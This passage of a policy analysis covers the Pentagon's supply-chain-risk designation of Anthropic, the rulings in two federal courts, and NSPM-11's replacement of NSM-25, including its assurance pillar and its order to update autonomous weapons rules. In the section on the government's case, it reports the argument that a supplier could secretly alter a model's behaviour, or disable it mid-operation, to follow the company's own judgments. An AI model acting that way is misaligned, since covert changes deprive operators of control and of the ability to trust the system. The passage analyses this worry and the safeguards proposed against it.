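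The second law allowed the Pentagon to go further than Bridgeman's article implied. On March 5 its chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from all the department's systems within 180 days and applied the prohibition to all defence contracts. An Army payroll office could have kept using Claude under Section 3252 alone, but the 2018 act probably prevents both that office and a contractor running the Army's payroll from doing so. Neither law would cover the contractor's own payroll or its hospital product.

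### The government's case

The government's best argument concerns future versions of Claude. Anthropic trains each new model, which completely replaces the old one, and nobody can inspect a trained model line by line like ordinary software. The government said in its filings that Anthropic could secretly alter a model's behavior in advance to follow the company's own "moral and policy judgments". Such a change might stay hidden until a commander depended on the system in combat. A contract allowing all lawful uses would not remove the danger, since a company willing to tamper with its model could sign the contract and do it anyway.

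Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave reasons for distrusting this company in particular. He said that at a December 2025 meeting its leaders had told the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The government argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused its terms without commenting publicly, and that courts should defer to the department's predictions about such risks.

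Thayer (2026) made a related argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to the uncertainty that arises when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over its lawful military uses. He was the only outside party to file a brief on the government's side in the D.C. Circuit.

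The worry about hidden changes is reasonable, because testing can miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances, but it applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its case against Anthropic depended on distrust of the company, for which Lin found little evidence. Nothing showed that the executive who asked about the operation had tried to stop it, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in it. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later, after Anthropic had explained that it has no access to models once the Pentagon deploys them, he discussed only the risk from model updates.

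Michael also kept negotiating after the designation. The next day, March 4, he wrote to Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." It is hard to believe he expected the company to sabotage US forces. The government's reason for seeking a supplier with fewer conditions falls well short of what Section 3252 requires, though the reason was respectable and nobody disputed the government's right to look for one.

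### The courts

Anthropic had to sue in two courts. The 2018 act sends challenges directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The company filed its other claims, including the challenge under Section 3252, in the federal district court in San Francisco.

On March 26, Lin temporarily blocked Trump's directive, Hegseth's statement and the Section 3252 designation. Her order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or stop it from lawfully changing suppliers. On April 8, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, but agreed to hear the case quickly. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed the financial harm to "a single private company" against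 the prospect of courts managing the Pentagon's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". As a result of the two rulings, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims in her final judgment on August 27. Like Bridgeman, she read Section 3252 as a law about covert sabotage that gave Hegseth no power over contractors' other business. She also found procedural faults that Bridgeman's article had not covered. Michael had written the risk assessment himself, although the Pentagon's regulations assigned that task to the intelligence under secretary, and nothing in the record showed that officials had considered milder measures. In her broadest findings, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic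 for its public criticism and had denied the company due process.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the exclusion under the 2018 act, while Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude posed a risk that the act covers. It also held that Hegseth had acted constitutionally, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The judges' questions in May had suggested this outcome. In Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas describes the model as "still unpredictable" and Rao calls it "a fundamental black box". On this approach, a supplier can be a risk even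 if it means no harm, because nobody can be sure what its product will do.

The two courts ruled on different statutes, so the September decision does not contradict Bridgeman's account of Section 3252. It also does not revive the ban on all commercial activity, because the restrictions it upheld concern the military's own use of Claude and contractors' use of it for Pentagon work. But her account matters less in practice, because the Pentagon can use the 2018 act instead to exclude an American AI company from its contracts, at least while the ruling stands.

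Critics said the decision went too far. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widened the meaning of supply chain risk and left contractors uncertain. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026), Frazier objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. Lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. Some companies may therefore stop using the products voluntarily, although Hegseth had no authority to order them to do so.

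On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argued that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse thought a rehearing was likely because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when he wrote on November 20, 2026.

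## How the Trump administration replaced the 2024 memorandum

On June 5, 2026, while both of Anthropic's lawsuits were still undecided, President Trump signed NSPM-11. It turned several of the Pentagon's demands in that dispute into policy for every national security agency. It also ended NSM-25, which had remained in effect for sixteen months after the Biden administration left office.

### From January 2025 to June 2026

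Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI on January 20, 2025. The revocation did not end NSM-25, which was a separate presidential directive. In the same order, Trump directed the national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend within 45 days which ones to rescind. Three days later, he ordered officials to find actions taken under Biden's AI order that conflicted with his own policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

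In April 2025 OMB replaced its 2024 guidance on civilian uses of AI with M-25-21, which kept a high-impact category, minimum safeguards and waivers. M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, so the 2024 Framework remained the formal policy for those. The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster* likewise describes NSM-25 as governing the field until NSPM-11 replaced it. Outsiders could not easily tell whether agencies were following the Framework.

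Accounts of NSPM-11 differ on how much of the old policy it removed. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, contains two expert assessments by Nguyen and Horowitz. CFR's introduction to them refers to the revocation of "certain restrictions", but section 3(f) of NSPM-11 is broader. It "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance", with no exceptions. NSPM-11 does not name the Framework, but NSM-25 had ordered the Framework and the White House released the two together, so "associated guidance" must include it. The status of agencies' internal rules is less clear. Section 3(e) requires agencies to update their policies once the new guidance is out, which suggests that some of the old ones stay in force until then.

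### The four pillars and the deadlines

NSPM-11 applies to the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that develops or uses national security systems. The White House text groups its policy under four "pillars":

- **Adoption:** agencies must remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give their staff the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** agencies should draw on commercial and open-source technology from a range of suppliers, and customize or build their own where security or the mission requires it.
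- **Assurance:** AI systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and agencies must test them and make sure that no supplier can switch them off.
- **Accountability:** agencies may not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance", and commanders and agency heads are responsible for compliance.

The surveillance rule forbids only what is already unlawful or unauthorized. Parts of the Framework's list have the same weakness. The rule does not address Amodei's complaint that AI enables kinds of surveillance existing law does not cover.

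Four documents were due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026: an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a policy for governing AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for access to computing power. Agencies had until October 3 to speed up purchases of new models, submit standard testing methods, and begin sharing data and models with one another. By the same date, they were to develop partnerships with AI companies to protect advanced models from theft and from "distillation", in which a rival trains its model on a stronger model's outputs.

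What replaces the Framework depends mostly on the governance policy. OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, are responsible for writing the policy, which should match civilian guidance such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate". A close match would bring back a high-impact category and minimum safeguards. But the qualification gives the drafters a lot of freedom, and NSPM-11 does not require them to publish the policy.

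### Control over suppliers

The assurance pillar contains the rule that most clearly comes from the Anthropic dispute. Agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which US forces depend. They must also ensure that no one can materially modify the system without the government's knowledge and approval. Because the rule covers what a supplier could do, officials can apply it without proving bad intent, which the Pentagon had trouble proving before Judge Lin.

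Under NSPM-11, a company that runs a model for an intelligence agency would have to tell the agency and wait for approval before replacing the model with a newer version, which the agency could test first. This is a sensible answer to the government's fear of hidden changes in model updates. The rule is harder to apply to security patches, because NSPM-11 does not define a material modification, and a slow approval could leave a known flaw unfixed.

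The rule has less bearing on restrictions like Anthropic's, because a contract term that prohibits autonomous weapons does not by itself give a company the technical means to stop anyone from using its model in one. NSPM-11 also leaves out the phrase "any lawful use", which Hegseth had ordered into Pentagon contracts in January. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, argues in his CFR assessment that the rule settles who controls a deployed system but not who decides what the system may lawfully do.

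Section 3(b) requires the Pentagon, the Director of National Intelligence and other agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The requirement also covers their work as subcontractors. The government can already end most contracts for its own convenience without alleging fault. Termination for default is harsher because the government treats the company as having failed to perform and can charge it the extra cost of a replacement.

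NSPM-11 does not define the "pattern of conduct". Its four pillars mostly set out duties for agencies, so a supplier has to guess which of its actions would count. Still, the power is much narrower than the ban on "any commercial activity" that Hegseth announced in February, because it affects only the company's government work.

Agency heads may grant exceptions for up to a year where national security requires them. Breaking Defense, a defence news site, read the memorandum as an invitation to every AI company except Anthropic. It also pointed out that the exceptions allow for the use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model the National Security Agency already uses.

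### The autonomous weapons directive

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon last revised in January 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a review process for autonomous weapons. NSPM-11 orders an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. It does not require looser rules, but the update must fit a policy of removing barriers to deployment.

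A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to warn him about the risks of a rushed revision. Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the danger if it fielded weapons faster, shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) quotes his concern that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm.

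Noah Tan argued for a modest revision in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security on July 24. He wrote that people confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised", and that the Pentagon should use the pending update to tighten its definitions. The confusion matters because a weapon's category helps determine how much review it gets.

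No revision appears to have been published by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have issued a revision without releasing it. Meanwhile, it is building an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes together. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command should begin operating by October 1, 2027. According to the memo, Hegseth can delegate whatever authority he already has if Congress does not legislate.

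### The two regimes compared

| | NSM-25 and the Framework | NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Nine specific uses | Censorship, ideological bias, and unauthorized or unlawful surveillance |
| High-impact safeguards | Risk assessment, realistic testing, operator training and monitoring | A general duty to test; details left to the new governance policy |
| Waivers | An agency's chief AI officer could waive safeguards for up to a year | No process for waiving safeguards; agency heads can keep a disfavoured supplier for up to a year |
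| Public reporting | Annual number of waivers and an unclassified oversight report | None required |
| External oversight | No outside approval; some information for Congress through civil liberties reports | No outside approval and no new reports to Congress |

The change in waivers shows a shift in priorities. The Framework's waivers excused agencies from safeguards, while NSPM-11's exceptions let them keep working with companies they would otherwise have to drop. Agency heads must report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days.

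NSPM-11 does not replace several specific protections. For example, it does not mention nuclear weapons, civilian casualty estimates or immigration decisions. The terrorism watchlist tool described earlier would still have to be lawful and reliable, but NSPM-11 itself would not require anyone to weigh the tool's benefits against the risk of listing the wrong people.

The two regimes differ least on external oversight. The 2024 rules gave no external regulator power over these systems, and neither does NSPM-11, which CFR's introduction describes as placing accountability in the military chain of command "rather than external regulators". The main loss for Congress is the Framework's instruction that civil liberties reports cover AI waivers, though the 2007 statute that requires those reports still applies.

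### The arguments over speed and accountability

The administration says that its predecessors "imposed undue bureaucracy" and allowed a dangerous dependence on single vendors while competitors pressed ahead. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) calls NSM-25 outdated and says it burdened AI adoption with "ideological mandates". The complaint about vendors is fair, since Claude was for a time the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud.

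The evidence of delay is weaker. NSPM-11 gives no example of a system that the 2024 rules delayed, and the military used AI heavily against Iran while those rules were still formally in force. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) cites a sworn statement by the Pentagon's chief AI officer that xAI's chatbot Grok had contributed to a targeting workflow. US forces used that workflow to direct more than 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets in 96 hours. The rules may have burdened intelligence agencies more, but the administration has not shown that they did.

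Its argument about command responsibility is better. NSPM-11 describes a chain of accountability from voters through the president and civilian leaders to the people who carry out a mission. A commander has the authority to stop using a system, and superiors know whom to hold responsible if it goes wrong, but they also need to find out what happened. The Just Security article points out that this is harder when flawed data, inaccurate outputs and operator error combine. The Framework's assessments and tests would have left records for such an inquiry, so they could have supported command responsibility.

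The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objects that the memorandum pays "lip service" to rights. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), EPIC complains that agencies no longer have a list of prohibited uses or concrete steps for protecting people. This is true of NSPM-11 itself, but EPIC does not mention the governance policy that might restore some of those steps. EPIC also objects to the phrase "American citizens" in the passages on privacy, because noncitizens in the United States have rights too. The memorandum cannot take those rights away, but an analyst who reads only its text could easily think that only citizens have them.

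The CFR assessments are more favourable. Nguyen sees the memorandum as an attempt to manage the government's dependence on technology that it did not build and cannot replicate. He approves of moving model testing inside the security agencies and making assurance a contract term. He also expects independent evaluation, but NSPM-11 does not require evaluators to be independent, whereas the Framework called for this where practicable.

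Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, finds "more continuity than change". He supports the emphasis on human accountability and says officials already expected to update Directive 3000.09. He has doubts about implementation because he thinks the White House has behaved as though executive power has no limits. There is continuity on weapons, which the Framework had mostly left to the directive, but it is much harder to see in intelligence work, where the Framework's safeguards mattered most.

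Bridgeman herself has no known public comment on NSPM-11.

### Action in Congress

Nguyen and Horowitz both look to Congress, which had taken some limited steps before NSPM-11. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, the annual law on military policy, provides for notification of waivers under Directive 3000.09, as AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* records. Notification helps only while the directive has requirements that officials might want to waive. The act also created a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI, which Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI policy wins in the NDAA* welcomed. LawAI, a legal research group, worries that the committee's busy senior members will delegate the work to officials with less authority.

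The main proposal since NSPM-11 is in the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 act, which the committee approved in June by 18 votes to 9. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the bill would write the existing weapons review into law. Autonomous weapons would need human supervision, a way to stop them and records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a database of failures and near misses. The bill would prohibit using AI to decide on a nuclear launch, which is firmer than the Framework's rule because a president could not withdraw it alone.

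Small Wars Journal (2026) suggests that these provisions would in effect override the revision Trump ordered. They would certainly limit it, since the Pentagon cannot drop a review that a statute requires. But the Senate text keeps the vague standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and urges the military to "maximize uses" of the technology. The Pentagon's testing office would also take on more work in a year when the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds.

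Other bills go further in some respects. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon's Use of AI* reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using AI for domestic surveillance of Americans and from deploying most fully autonomous weapons. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would require proof that a weapon's error rate is no higher than a trained human operator's. The Just Security article on civilian protection finds that none of these bills fully defines meaningful human control. It also raises the question of whether operators who must approve hundreds of AI-generated targets in a short time can really exercise judgement. The Senate committee's list of technical features does not address this.

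The House passed its own version of the act in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The earlier House draft had no comparable requirements for human control, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Senate NDAA draft strengthens human oversight of autonomous weapons*. A separate bipartisan House bill would add such requirements (Axios, 2026, *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*).

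The Senate committee's provisions deal mainly with weapons and the military. They would do little about a watchlist tool at the National Counterterrorism Center, which is outside the Pentagon. Their limits on domestic surveillance are also less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills. Nguyen wants Congress to use the annual intelligence legislation as well, and to write the ban on unlawful domestic surveillance into statute.

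Congress had still not passed the 2027 defence act by December 3, 2026. *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026) reports that Senate leaders were trying to combine it with a temporary spending bill before government funding ran out on December 11, and hoped to release the text of a deal within days.
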